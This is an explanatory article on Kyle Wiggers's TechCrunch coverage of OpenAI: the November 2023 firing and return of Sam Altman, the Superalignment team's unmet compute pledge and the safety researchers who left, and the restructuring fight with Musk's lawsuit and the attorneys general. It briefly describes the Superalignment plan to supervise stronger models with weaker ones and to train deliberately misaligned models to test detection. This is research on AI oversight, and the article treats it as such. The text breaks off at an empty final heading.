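# Kyle Wiggers's TechCrunch reporting on OpenAI's board crisis, safety departures and restructuring

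## Wiggers, OpenAI's structure and the firing of Sam Altman

Kyle Wiggers is a technology journalist who covered artificial intelligence for the news site TechCrunch from March 2022 to June 2025. He wrote about OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, as it fired its chief executive and took him back within a week, broke up the team it had formed to find ways of controlling AI much more capable than people, and announced a plan to become a more conventional business. OpenAI disclosed little, but later testimony, court papers and investigations make it possible to check what beat reporting like his caught and what it missed.

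Wiggers came to TechCrunch from VentureBeat, where he also wrote about AI. Before that he had worked at Digital Trends and XDA Developers, and as a search-traffic editor at Fatherly. His first day at TechCrunch was 28 March 2022, according to *Wiggers departs VentureBeat for TechCrunch* (Roush, 2022), published by the trade site Talking Biz News. He became AI editor only in March 2025, according to the same site's *Wiggers named AI editor at TechCrunch* (Roush, 2025), so he covered the events of 2023 and 2024 as a reporter. On 6 June 2025, the site's *AI editor Wiggers leaving TechCrunch* (Roush, 2025) reported that he would leave the following week for a job in communications.

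### Who could dismiss the chief executive

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a charity. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* recounts that the founders had also considered a government project, which they thought unworkable, and a venture-backed startup. They rejected the startup because they did not want a single for-profit company to hold the superintelligence they hoped to build. But a charity cannot offer investors a return, and OpenAI came to need far more money than donors would give, mostly for staff and for the computing power to train and run AI models.

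In 2019, OpenAI created a capped-profit company, which it described at the time as a partnership. The nonprofit was the general partner, which runs the business. Investors and employees were limited partners, who share in the profits but don't run the business. Each limited partner agreed in advance to a cap on its returns, and anything above the cap went to the nonprofit. At a cap of 100 times, for example, an investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion.

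Two further rules protected the directors' independence. Only a minority could hold a financial stake in the partnership at one time, and only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

A purple box at the top of the paperwork for investors and employees warned them who was in charge. *OpenAI's Fault Lines* (Collins-Burke, 2025), an article in a University of Oregon student journal, quotes the operating agreement's advice to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation".

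By 2023 OpenAI's structure had more layers, with a holding company for employees and investors and a large minority stake for Microsoft, but the nonprofit board still controlled the company. Microsoft had invested $13 billion but had no board seat. Fortune (2023) pointed out that big investors in most private companies sit on the board and have a say in how the business is run. At OpenAI they had no power at that level. Karen Brenner of New York University's business school told Fortune (2023) that the directors could "essentially take decisions unilaterally". Employees could own a share of the profits, but they also had no vote on who ran the company.

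The board's own rules made a dismissal easy to carry out. Under bylaws dating from January 2016, a majority of directors could remove any other director by written consent, with no warning and no formal meeting. Three directors had left earlier in 2023, which brought the board down to six: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the chairman and president; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo of the question-and-answer site Quora, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, a researcher at a Georgetown University policy centre. On a board of nine, four votes would have fallen short. On a board of six they were enough. (OpenAI has since changed its corporate form: Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, announced a recapitalisation that October, with the nonprofit renamed the OpenAI Foundation.)

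### Five days in November 2023

- Friday 17 November: Around noon in California the board dismissed Altman, who took the video call while at the Las Vegas Grand Prix. Microsoft learned of it about a minute before the public did. The board named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. Brockman, who had lost his board seat as well, resigned within hours, and three senior researchers followed him.
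- Saturday 18 November: Microsoft and the investment firm Thrive Capital pressed for Altman's return. The directors agreed in principle to resign, then let the deadline pass.
- Sunday 19 November: Altman and Brockman came to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as mediator. The talks failed, and the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch.
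- Monday 20 November: Microsoft said it would take on Altman and Brockman to lead a new research team. In a letter, 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed it and apologised for his part.
- Tuesday 21 and Wednesday 22 November: The two sides reached a deal and Altman returned as chief executive. The new board consisted of Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, as chair, the economist Larry Summers, and D'Angelo, the only director to stay on. Altman and Brockman did not get their seats back, and Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct.

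The employees won even though they had no legal power over the board. They could leave, and Microsoft had offered to match their pay if they did. Many of them also had money at stake, because the dismissal had put in doubt a share sale, led by Thrive, that valued the company at $86 billion. Nearly 97 percent of the staff signed the letter, but it's hard to say how many did so out of loyalty to Altman and how many to protect the sale.

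Collins-Burke concludes from all this that the nonprofit board could not withstand commercial pressure, but a better-prepared board might have held out longer. The directors gave no reasons that anyone could check, and they did not warn the people whose support they would need by Monday. Platformer argued roughly this at the time, saying that the directors had botched the job but that somebody still had to do it. Collins-Burke proposes a staff vote before the board hires or fires top executives. That would have kept Altman in place without a crisis, but it would also have left the nonprofit with little control.

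### The first reports

Wiggers wrote TechCrunch's story that Friday, *Sam Altman ousted as OpenAI's CEO*. Like dozens of others that day, it was based on OpenAI's own announcement. Slashdot's *Sam Altman fired as CEO of OpenAI* reproduced part of the text, in which the directors wrote that after a "deliberative review process" they had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered them in doing their job. The rest of the announcement, as given in TelecomTV's *OpenAI announces leadership transition*, mostly thanked Altman, praised Murati and listed the directors.

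A reporter could learn from this who was leaving, who was taking over and the official reason, but not what Altman had concealed, who had complained about him, whether the dispute concerned the safety of OpenAI's products, or whether anyone had raised the accusation with Altman before acting on it. There was also no hint that the decision might be reversed within the week.

Other outlets pursued those questions with sources inside the company, most of them anonymous. Several people told The Verge that employees learned of the firing from the public announcement. The Information described a staff dispute over AI safety that began well before the dismissal, and broke the news of the three researchers' resignations. Bloomberg reported a personal quarrel, saying that Altman had reduced Sutskever's role in October and that Sutskever and his allies objected to Altman's efforts to raise billions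 for a chip venture using OpenAI's name. The technology journalist Kara Swisher identified Sutskever as central to the removal and attributed the break to Altman's drive for profit, which had come to a head at a developer conference earlier that month. Kevin Roose of the New York Times reported that Sutskever defended the decision at a staff meeting and denied that it was a hostile takeover. Axios obtained an internal memo that ruled out "malfeasance" as the cause.

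This was much more than the announcement contained, but it didn't give a single explanation. Within about two days, reports cited safety, commerce, a chip venture and a demotion as causes, while the memo by Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, blamed a breakdown in communication. Some of the people talking to reporters had also taken sides. The New Yorker later reported that Altman spent the weekend at his San Francisco home planning his return with a communications consultant, lawyers and former staff, and that Brian Chesky, the head of Airbnb, sent a journalist negative information about the board. Stories based on the announcement had less detail, but readers knew whose account they were reading.

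Wiggers returned to the subject on Monday 20 November with *Investors Are Souring on OpenAI's Nonprofit Governance Model*. Collins-Burke cites the article only to say that OpenAI "reportedly" capped returns at 100 times an investor's initial stake. The cap may not have been the same for every investor, because OpenAI explained in 2019 that each limited partner negotiated its own, and Collins-Burke does not mention this. The citation also does not show which investors, if any, Wiggers had spoken to.

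The claim in the headline is easier to test, and it has held up well. Nadella said the same day that he wanted changes in how OpenAI was governed; "surprises are bad", he told Bloomberg. Daniel Loeb, a hedge fund manager who held Microsoft shares, called OpenAI's governance "stunningly poor". Several investors considered writing their stakes down to zero, and some considered suing. For the investors, the board's reasons for firing Altman were a less lasting problem than the fact that four people could do it, which Wiggers was writing about before Altman returned.

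### What the board had against Altman

In May 2024, Toner became the first person who had voted on Altman's firing to explain the board's reasons in detail, in a podcast interview that Fortune (2024) and others reported. She said that for years Altman had withheld information from the directors, misrepresented what was happening at the company and in some cases engaged in "outright lying to the board". For example, she said, the directors had no advance notice of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and learned about it on Twitter. She also said Altman had not told them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, while presenting himself as a director with no financial interest in the company, and had several times given them inaccurate information about the few formal safety processes OpenAI had.

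OpenAI had promised in 2019 that directors with a stake in the partnership would not vote on decisions where financial interests and its mission conflicted. The fund was a separate vehicle, so owning it may not have broken that rule. It still matters, because a board cannot apply any rule about financial interests if it doesn't know what interests its directors have.

Toner was not a neutral witness. She had co-written a paper that criticised the release of ChatGPT and praised the caution of Anthropic, a rival company, and Altman had reportedly tried to push her off the board over it. She also said she could not share all her examples, but the ones she did share were specific. Other directors could contradict her on whether they knew about ChatGPT or the fund, which they could not do with a general charge of dishonesty.

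She also said that two executives had complained to the board of "psychological abuse" by Altman and had brought screenshots and other documents. Fortune (2025) later noted that both Murati and Sutskever had questioned whether Altman was fit for the role, citing an article by Karen Hao in the Atlantic for Murati's doubts. In their announcement of 17 November, the directors expressed "the utmost confidence" in Murati as the new chief executive and listed Sutskever as a director, but did not mention the part either had played. By that Sunday, according to Bloomberg, Murati was trying to rehire Altman.

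In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in the New Yorker that Sutskever and others, at the board's request, had compiled a dossier of about 70 pages of internal messages, documents and photos, with annotations. It accused Altman of a "consistent pattern" of behaviour, beginning with lying, and of misrepresenting facts to executives and directors, particularly about safety. The reporters also drew on memos by Dario Amodei, who had left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes their description of the memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations".

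People in Silicon Valley had wondered for more than two years what single thing Sutskever had seen. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, an interview with their editor, Marantz said they had found an accumulation of smaller episodes, rather than one decisive one, that convinced Sutskever and others they could not trust Altman with the technology. Some were trivial. Colleagues recalled Altman claiming to be a champion table tennis player and then turning out to be one of the worst in the office; Altman said this was probably a joke. Others were serious, including an allegation that he had deceived directors and executives about the safety testing a product required. This fits Toner's account, though the two may share sources.

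The reporters had spoken to more than a hundred people, some of whom defended Altman. Some of his critics thought he was dangerous, while others saw only bad management, of a kind that would also worry a purely commercial board. Farrow's own view was relatively mild. He said Altman had acknowledged some of the problem, attributed it to a habit of trying to please people, and said he had changed over time.

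### Whether it was about safety, and whether it was fair

WilmerHale, the law firm that investigated Altman's firing for OpenAI's new board, found that it resulted from a loss of trust between him and the previous board. The firm conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, and OpenAI published a summary of its findings in March 2024. WilmerHale found that the decision was not driven by concerns about product safety or security, the pace of AI development, OpenAI's finances or what the company had told investors and customers. Lightcap's memo is also evidence against the idea that the board acted out of fear of the technology. Readers in November 2023 had good reason to think it had, because Reuters reported on 22 November that researchers had warned the directors about a breakthrough in Q*, a project aimed at mathematical reasoning.

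This seems at first to conflict with Toner's account, since one of her main examples concerns safety. Most likely, the directors thought they could not rely on what Altman told them, and safety was one of the subjects where they most needed to, even if they did not think a particular product was dangerous. On that reading, "not consistently candid" was their actual complaint, stated without the evidence. WilmerHale similarly found that the public statement accurately described the board's decision and its reasons. The early reports that repeated the phrase therefore gave the right reason, although their readers could not tell what it referred to.

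The announcement was less reliable on how the board had reached its decision. The directors described a deliberative review, but WilmerHale found that they had acted on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond to their concerns. The dossier shows that they had done some research, but it presented only one side's case, and Sutskever, who had helped compile it, then voted on the dismissal. WilmerHale also found that the directors had expected the dismissal to ease the company's internal management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise OpenAI.

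WilmerHale found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", the best-known line of the summary, and in the same sentence that the board had acted within its broad discretion in dismissing him. The directors were therefore free to fire or keep him, and the summary contains no finding on whether he had misled them. Many people took the line as an acquittal, and Collins-Burke overstates it in writing that the review cleared Altman of any wrongdoing. Taylor's board went further than the review, declaring its full confidence in Altman and Brockman and giving Altman back his seat.

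The review's reliability depends on details that OpenAI has not made public. Taylor and Summers, who chose the law firm and oversaw its work, had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back (OpenAI, 2023). OpenAI released a summary of several paragraphs but, according to the New Yorker, never released a written report, which many employees and executives had expected to see. Altman told the magazine that the directors who joined later had received oral briefings on the findings, but someone involved in the process disputed that.

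## The Superalignment team's computing power and the safety departures

In May 2024, six months after Altman's return, both leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team resigned and the company broke up the team. Wiggers reported that OpenAI had often refused the team compute (computing power, mostly from specialised chips). OpenAI had publicly promised a large amount of compute for this work, so his report suggested a broken promise. The promise was worded more loosely than most people who repeated it seem to have noticed, and how badly OpenAI broke it depends on that wording.

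### What OpenAI pledged

OpenAI announced the team on 5 July 2023 in a post by the team's two leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment (the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend). Developers train chatbots to behave well partly by having people judge their answers. That stops working once a system is so capable that people can't tell whether its answers are good. Sutskever and Leike gave themselves four years to find a better method.

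The plan in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) needed a lot of compute. The team wanted to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then run it on a vast scale. To get there, the team would use AI systems to help grade the work of other AI systems, search models automatically for bad behaviour and for problems in their internals, and train some misaligned models to check that its tests caught them. Researchers with a small budget can try parts of this plan but can't carry out all of it.

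OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". "To date" limits the pledge to a fifth of what the company had secured by July 2023, however much it bought later. If it had 100 units of compute then, the pledge covers 20 of them, or 5 a year if OpenAI spreads them evenly. If the company's compute then doubles to 200 units, 5 units are 2.5% of it. Someone who had heard that the team would get 20% of OpenAI's compute would expect 40 units, eight times as much.

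On a more generous reading, OpenAI would set aside 20 units for the work in each of the four years, which would still be only 10% of the doubled fleet.

The post was also unclear about who would get the compute. Its opening lines mention the new team and the 20% together, but further down OpenAI dedicates the compute to the problem as a whole and says it expects "many teams" to contribute. Leike gave both versions in a single sentence that month, in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, when he said OpenAI was committing the compute "to this effort, or to the effort of aligning superintelligence". The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours greatly overstated the promise when it introduced its own interview with him, telling listeners that OpenAI would give the project "over 20% of their computational resources".

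### Two resignations and a list of complaints

Sutskever announced his departure on 14 May 2024. He had voted to dismiss Altman the previous November, but he left on friendly terms, at least in public. He wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system as capable as a person. Leike followed almost immediately, posting "I resigned". Fortune (2024) listed three other safety researchers who had already left: Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders and Leopold Aschenbrenner. OpenAI had reportedly fired Aschenbrenner for leaking information.

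Leike gave his reasons for resigning in a series of posts on X on Friday 17 May. (Some accounts date his resignation to that day.) He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time" and that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He wanted OpenAI to put much more effort into preparing for its next models, including their security, monitoring and effects on society. In two sentences about compute, he wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for some months and had sometimes been "struggling for compute", which made the research harder and harder to do.

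Bloomberg reported the same day that OpenAI had dissolved the team. About 25 people were still on it, and the company moved them to other jobs.

### One person from the team

Wiggers's report for TechCrunch came out within about a day of Leike's posts. Its central claim is known from other writers' quotations. *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI* (2024), a running post on an online forum, quotes the report as saying that requests for compute were "often denied", which blocked the team from doing its work, according to someone on the team. Longer quotations from the same days add that the requests were for a fraction of the promised 20%, a detail the forum post cut. So the complaint was that the team was often denied even a modest part of its promised compute, which is more serious than a delay in receiving the full amount.

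A member of the team could know firsthand that OpenAI often refused its requests for chips, either from making those requests or from hearing colleagues complain in meetings. But the same person might not know the team's total allocation, how it compared with other teams' or why managers had said no. Every research group at an AI company wants more chips than it has, so a refusal alone doesn't show that OpenAI was neglecting safety. Readers also couldn't tell whether the source was senior or junior, or had fallen out with the company.

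Leike's posts helped with some of this. He had run the team, and he took a risk by speaking under his own name. Vox had just reported that OpenAI made departing employees sign agreements never to criticise it, under threat of losing equity they had already earned. Altman replied that the company had never taken back anyone's equity and that he had not known about the provision. Leike's complaint matched the TechCrunch report on the main point, that a shortage of compute was holding up the research, but it was milder. He wrote that this happened "sometimes", and in the posts about compute he mentioned neither the 20% nor any refused request. He may also have been Wiggers's source, or have worked closely with whoever was, so the two accounts may not be independent.

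In the passage that others quoted, Wiggers wrote that OpenAI had promised the team "20% of the company's compute resources". He left out that the promise covered only compute "secured to date" and was spread over four years. He attributed his description to his source, but the exact terms had been on OpenAI's website since the previous July.

The Blaze's *OpenAI created the 'Superalignment' team to help keep 'superintelligent' AI safe* made a stronger claim than the TechCrunch passage it quoted. It said the promised 20% "never manifested", but OpenAI could often have denied requests and still have delivered a good part of the 20%. The article's subheading also called the compute "funding", and the article credited TechCrunch without mentioning that the information came from one unnamed person. The Blaze's version turned out to be closer to what other sources said a few days later, but its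 writer could not have known that from the TechCrunch passage.

### Six sources at Fortune

On Tuesday 21 May, Fortune published a much fuller investigation, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), based on accounts from about six people familiar with the team's work. All of them said the team had never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

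They also explained how the refusals worked. OpenAI set each team's compute budget every quarter, and the Superalignment team's share was far below what the pledge had led it to expect. Between budgets, researchers could request extra capacity, known as "flex" compute, for new projects, but managers routinely rejected the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions.

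Despite the shortage of computing power, the team published experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, a small-scale version of people supervising a system more capable than they are. According to one source, the shortage stopped the team's more ambitious projects.

Five sources said that the shortage got worse after the fight over Altman's dismissal, while another said that it had existed from the beginning. Both accounts could be true. According to Kahn's sources, Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments over compute, and after November he had no access to its work and no part in running it, though other reports said that he led it remotely. If the shortage became serious only then, it was a result of the boardroom fight, but if it was serious from the start, OpenAI had never budgeted for the compute it pledged.

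One of the sources also said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It might have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1 or 2% a year for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. The published wording allows the last reading, under which OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing by May 2024 without yet breaking its promise. That would be a strange way to run a four-year project, since the researchers would have had little time left to use most of their compute.

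Kahn's sources, like Wiggers's, were anonymous. They said they feared for their jobs, their equity or both. They all knew the team's work, so they probably shared its view of how much compute it deserved. Wiggers's source may have been one of them. But six people are much harder to dismiss than one, and the disagreement over dates makes it less likely that they had agreed on a story. They also knew about budgets, who made the decisions and roughly how far the total fell short, which a single researcher whose request was refused might not. Wiggers had reported the basic claim correctly several days earlier, but Kahn provided the evidence that OpenAI had failed to deliver the promised compute.

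### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI described the closure as a reorganisation. According to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), the company said it would integrate the team's work more deeply with its research teams and had begun doing so "weeks ago". If so, the decision came before the two resignations. John Schulman, another co-founder, was apparently going to take over the alignment work.

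Altman agreed with Leike that the company had "a lot more to do". The next day he and Brockman published a longer reply, saying that OpenAI was willing to delay releases over safety concerns. They emphasized testing models that the company was already developing, whereas the Superalignment team had worked on methods for much more powerful ones. The parts of the reply that Axios and Fortune reported do not address the missing compute.

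A company can reasonably spread safety work across its teams. Google and Meta had made similar changes, and Axios summarised the companies' argument that safety work should take place throughout the business rather than in a separate team. Critics answered that a dedicated team is the best way to secure resources and influence decisions. The Superalignment team is a weak example for the critics, because it was a dedicated team with a public pledge behind it and still didn't get the promised chips. But its members at least knew what the team had asked for and received. Once OpenAI had scattered them across other groups, it became much harder to add up how much compute the problem was getting.

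On a strict reading, the reorganisation didn't end the pledge either. OpenAI had pledged the compute to the problem over four years, ending in mid-2027, so it could in principle still have delivered the full amount through other teams.

### How much compute the team received

The first estimate of the share came two years later, in the New Yorker investigation of April 2026, which thezvi quotes in the newsletter post *OpenAI #16*. Four people who had worked on or closely with the team told Farrow and Marantz that it had received 1 to 2% of the company's compute. A researcher on the team said most of this was on "the oldest cluster with the worst chips". The researchers believed OpenAI was keeping its better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes.

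The team may have received more than a tenth of what it was promised, even though the New Yorker's figure is 1 or 2% and the pledge was 20%, because the two percentages may have different bases. The pledge was a share of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023, while the New Yorker's figure is a share of "the company's compute", presumably at the time when the team was using it. In the invented example, 1 to 2% of the doubled fleet is 2 to 4 units a year. That is a tenth to a fifth of the pledge if OpenAI owed 20 units every year, but 40 to 80% of it if OpenAI owed 5. The true shortfall is uncertain without OpenAI's own allocation records, because the real fleet may have grown faster or more slowly than this, and old chips count for less than new ones.

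The New Yorker also reported that when Leike complained to Murati about the compute, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. Her answer makes the modest reading harder to believe, since an executive who thought that OpenAI had to provide only 5 units a year, or could leave most of the compute until 2027, would more likely have told him that the company was on schedule. It also supports the Fortune source who said that the trouble had been there from the start.

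Even so, the pledge was useful to OpenAI. In the spring of 2023, Altman talked about endowing a prize for alignment research, but he later settled on an in-house team and promised it computing power potentially worth more than a billion dollars. Leike told the New Yorker that the effort had been "a pretty effective retention tool".

The New Yorker's sources were mostly former insiders with reason to feel let down, and some of them may have talked to Fortune in 2024. Leike had also joined a competitor, Anthropic, later in May 2024 to lead similar research, and Wiggers covered the move for TechCrunch. The job gives Leike an interest in how OpenAI looks, but his 2026 complaint is consistent with what he wrote when he left OpenAI, before he had announced a new employer.

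### More departures and closures

People kept leaving, and in August 2024 *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported a former researcher's estimate that nearly half of the staff who had once worked on AGI safety were gone. This was again one person's estimate, and people leave companies for many reasons, but by then OpenAI had lost the leaders of its main long-term safety project and several of their colleagues.

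OpenAI has reorganised its safety work several times since. In July 2026 Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems for two years, left as the company merged its safety and research teams under one vice president, Mia Glaese. In *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, Stan (2026) noted that the merger was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put safety under a research lead.

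A month later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether its models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied it. Constantin (2026) based *OpenAI preparedness team*, an article for The Next Web, on the Financial Times report, and the next day had to add the denial and an admission that the site should have asked OpenAI for comment first. The Financial Times had reported that senior staff in existing teams now handled biological risks, cyber risks and other subjects separately. OpenAI's statement described much the same arrangement, with everyone reporting to its head of safety, Saachi Jain, but the company and the newspaper disagreed about whether that still amounted to a Preparedness team.

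The mission alignment team, which OpenAI closed earlier in 2026, was a smaller effort than the Superalignment team. Altman had announced it in September 2024, on the day Murati said she was leaving. Its job was to promote OpenAI's stated mission of making AGI benefit everyone, which differed considerably from the Superalignment team's research, and it had not been promised a fifth of OpenAI's computing power. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, the team's seven employees moved to other teams, and Joshua Achiam, who had led it, became OpenAI's "chief futurist".

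## The for-profit plan, from court filing to completed restructuring

In 2024, while its safety researchers were leaving, OpenAI was looking for a way to replace its capped-profit company with a structure more familiar to investors. The business would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public mission alongside shareholders' interests. The future of the nonprofit board's power over the business was much less clear. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left in 2018, asked a court to stop the change before OpenAI had published a plan, and Wiggers covered the request for TechCrunch.

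### Musk's request for an injunction

Musk had been suing OpenAI for much of 2024. By November he had added Microsoft as a defendant and his own AI company, xAI, as a plaintiff. His lawyers filed the new request, for a preliminary injunction, on Friday 29 November, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk asks US court again to block OpenAI’s for-profit conversion* (2024). The injunction would have stopped the conversion until the court decided the lawsuit.

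Wiggers's earlier reports had relied on a company announcement and an unnamed member of a research team, but anyone can check this one against the court filing it describes. The filing is still one side's case, written by lawyers to win, so Wiggers could have reported it accurately even if none of its allegations were true.

The Decoder summarised his report and credited TechCrunch. According to the summary, Musk's lawyers argued that OpenAI might not have enough money to pay damages if Musk won, citing Altman's alleged personal gains as evidence. They also accused OpenAI and Microsoft of breaking US antitrust law by telling investors not to fund competitors, which would include xAI. The Decoder noted that OpenAI's latest funding round depended on the conversion, and that Musk had supported a for-profit model in OpenAI's early days because he feared falling behind.

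The argument about damages makes more sense as a legal move than as news about OpenAI's finances. Courts usually refuse an injunction if money could repair the harm later, so Musk's lawyers had to show that it couldn't. One possible reason is that the defendant would be unable to pay.

Reuters had already reported the claim about investors, and Musk's lawyers relied on press coverage when they made it in court. When TechCrunch then covered the filing, a reader who remembered the Reuters story could easily have thought that a second source had confirmed it.

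### Shares in place of control

OpenAI (2024) published its plan on 27 December, four weeks after Musk's request. The capped-profit company would become a Delaware public benefit corporation, with ordinary shares and OpenAI's mission as its stated public benefit. The nonprofit would receive shares at a value set by independent financial advisers. The corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit would hire its own staff and do charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science.

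OpenAI justified the change mostly by its need for capital. As a charity it had raised $137 million in cash. In 2019 it estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion, and by the end of 2024 it cited the hundreds of billions that large companies were investing in AI. Investors were willing to back OpenAI on that scale, it wrote, but they needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". It also objected that the existing structure did not allow the board to directly consider the interests of the people financing the mission.

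A public benefit corporation gives its directors more freedom to pursue a mission than an ordinary company does, but it doesn't oblige them to put the mission first. If OpenAI had a very profitable product that might be dangerous, the nonprofit board could have held it back even if investors lost everything. The directors of a public benefit corporation could also hold it back, but they would have to weigh the shareholders' losses, and they could release it after giving the danger some thought. Under the December plan, those directors would have made the decision, and the nonprofit would have been only a shareholder.

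Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, saw "red flags" in the plan, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024). One was that OpenAI had not explained how it would divide voting rights. He also worried that a well-funded nonprofit would make it easier for the corporation to become a "normal company", because people could point to the charity's good works while the business set prices and safety measures as it liked.

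Encode (2024), a youth-led group that campaigns for responsible AI, asked the court to block the restructuring, arguing that it would undermine OpenAI's commitment to put public safety first. Encode announced its brief on 29 December, with support from Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and AI researcher. It filed as an *amicus curiae*, an outsider who offers a court arguments in someone else's case. Its *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024) backed only the part of Musk's request that concerned the restructuring and did not adopt his antitrust claims.

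### The ruling of March 2025

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers denied the injunction on 4 March 2025. The main question was whether Musk's donations, roughly $45 million by his lawyers' count, had created a charitable trust, which would have legally bound OpenAI to use the money for its intended purpose. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* (2025) reported that she called this a "toss-up". That was not enough for an injunction, which required Musk to show that he was likely to win.

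The evidence was a series of emails in which Altman and Brockman reassured Musk about their motives. The judge found them "highly suggestive", but there was no contract. At a hearing in February, she had remarked that Musk's donations were a lot of money to hand over "on a handshake" (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025, *Federal judge denies Elon Musk’s request to block OpenAI for-profit conversion*). There were also signs that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company himself. Still, she rejected OpenAI's claim that there was "no evidence" it had sought his donations on specific terms.

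Weeks before the ruling, Musk and other investors had offered $97.4 billion for control of OpenAI. The judge wrote that the bid undermined his claim of irreparable harm, which weakened his argument that he needed urgent help.

Musk's antitrust claim did much worse. Gonzalez Rogers called the newspaper articles about investors "classic hearsay" and noted that xAI could not produce a sworn statement from even one investor. In a sworn statement quoted in Courthouse News' *No injunction for Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (2025), Altman denied telling any investor in the October 2024 round that they could invest only if they agreed not to fund rivals, and said that as far as he knew nobody else at OpenAI had done so. Gonzalez Rogers also saw no evidence of an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft to keep money from rivals.

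The judge found that Musk's lawyers had not proved the allegation, but did not find that the original news reports were wrong. Altman's denial was also fairly narrow. He denied that OpenAI had set a formal condition in one funding round, but the company could have made its preferences known to investors without setting one. The allegation still rested on anonymous accounts in the press, roughly as it had before Musk's lawyers filed it.

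The ruling was better for Musk on the restructuring than the headlines suggested. Gonzalez Rogers wrote that if a trust had been created, the balance of hardship would "certainly tip" his way. Because of the public interest and the possible harm from an unlawful conversion, she offered to try that claim in the autumn of 2025, although the whole case would probably not have been ready until 2027 or 2028. Musk's lawyer said he would accept the offer, and OpenAI also welcomed the ruling.

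### OpenAI changes its plan

Twelve former employees tried to join the case in April 2025, arguing that OpenAI would "fundamentally violate its mission" if the nonprofit gave up control of the business, according to Slashdot's *Ex-OpenAI Staffers File Amicus Brief Opposing the Company's For-Profit Transition* (2025). They included Kokotajlo and Saunders, two of the safety researchers who had left before Leike.

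OpenAI replied that "our nonprofit isn't going anywhere", in a statement quoted by Fortune (2025), and pointed out that some of the former employees now worked at Anthropic, itself a public benefit corporation. But the former employees were worried that the nonprofit would lose control, which could happen even if it continued to exist. Gonzalez Rogers later rejected their brief, writing that it did not help with the order before her. She had accepted Encode's brief, which addressed the injunction while she was still considering it.

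The same month, legal scholars, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In Not for Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025), they argued that OpenAI's charitable purpose was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, which is different from building AGI. If that is right, OpenAI's need for capital isn't enough to justify the restructuring. More money might help it build AGI sooner, but the charity would have sold its power to decide how the company built and used AGI, and a large budget for hospitals and schools would be a poor substitute for that power.

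The attorneys general were better placed than Musk to act on this because they oversee charities on the public's behalf and did not have to prove that anyone had made them a promise. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (October 2025) dates the start of Attorney General Kathy Jennings's review to more than a year earlier, which was before both Musk's injunction request and the December plan.

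On 5 May 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that its nonprofit would keep control of the business after all. The business would still become a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit would own a large block of its shares. Taylor, the board's chair, said the directors had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. He didn't mention Musk, whose lawsuit may have added to the pressure, especially after the judge offered an early trial, but OpenAI had good reason not to give Musk credit.

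The main fear behind the injunction request was well founded when Wiggers reported it, because the December plan would have taken control away from the nonprofit. Jennings's office later described the plan similarly, and OpenAI then dropped that part of it.

The plan did not restore the cap on investors' returns. Altman told employees that the cap had made sense when one company might dominate AGI, but not with many strong competitors, and that everyone would now hold ordinary stock. This was a large concession by the nonprofit. If a $10 million investment with a $1 billion cap grew to $3 billion, the nonprofit would once have received the $2 billion above the cap. Now the investor keeps all $3 billion, and the nonprofit gains only through its own shares. The cap was meant for the case in which OpenAI became valuable enough for investors to reach it. If that never happens, the nonprofit loses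 nothing from the cap's removal.

### The terms of October 2025

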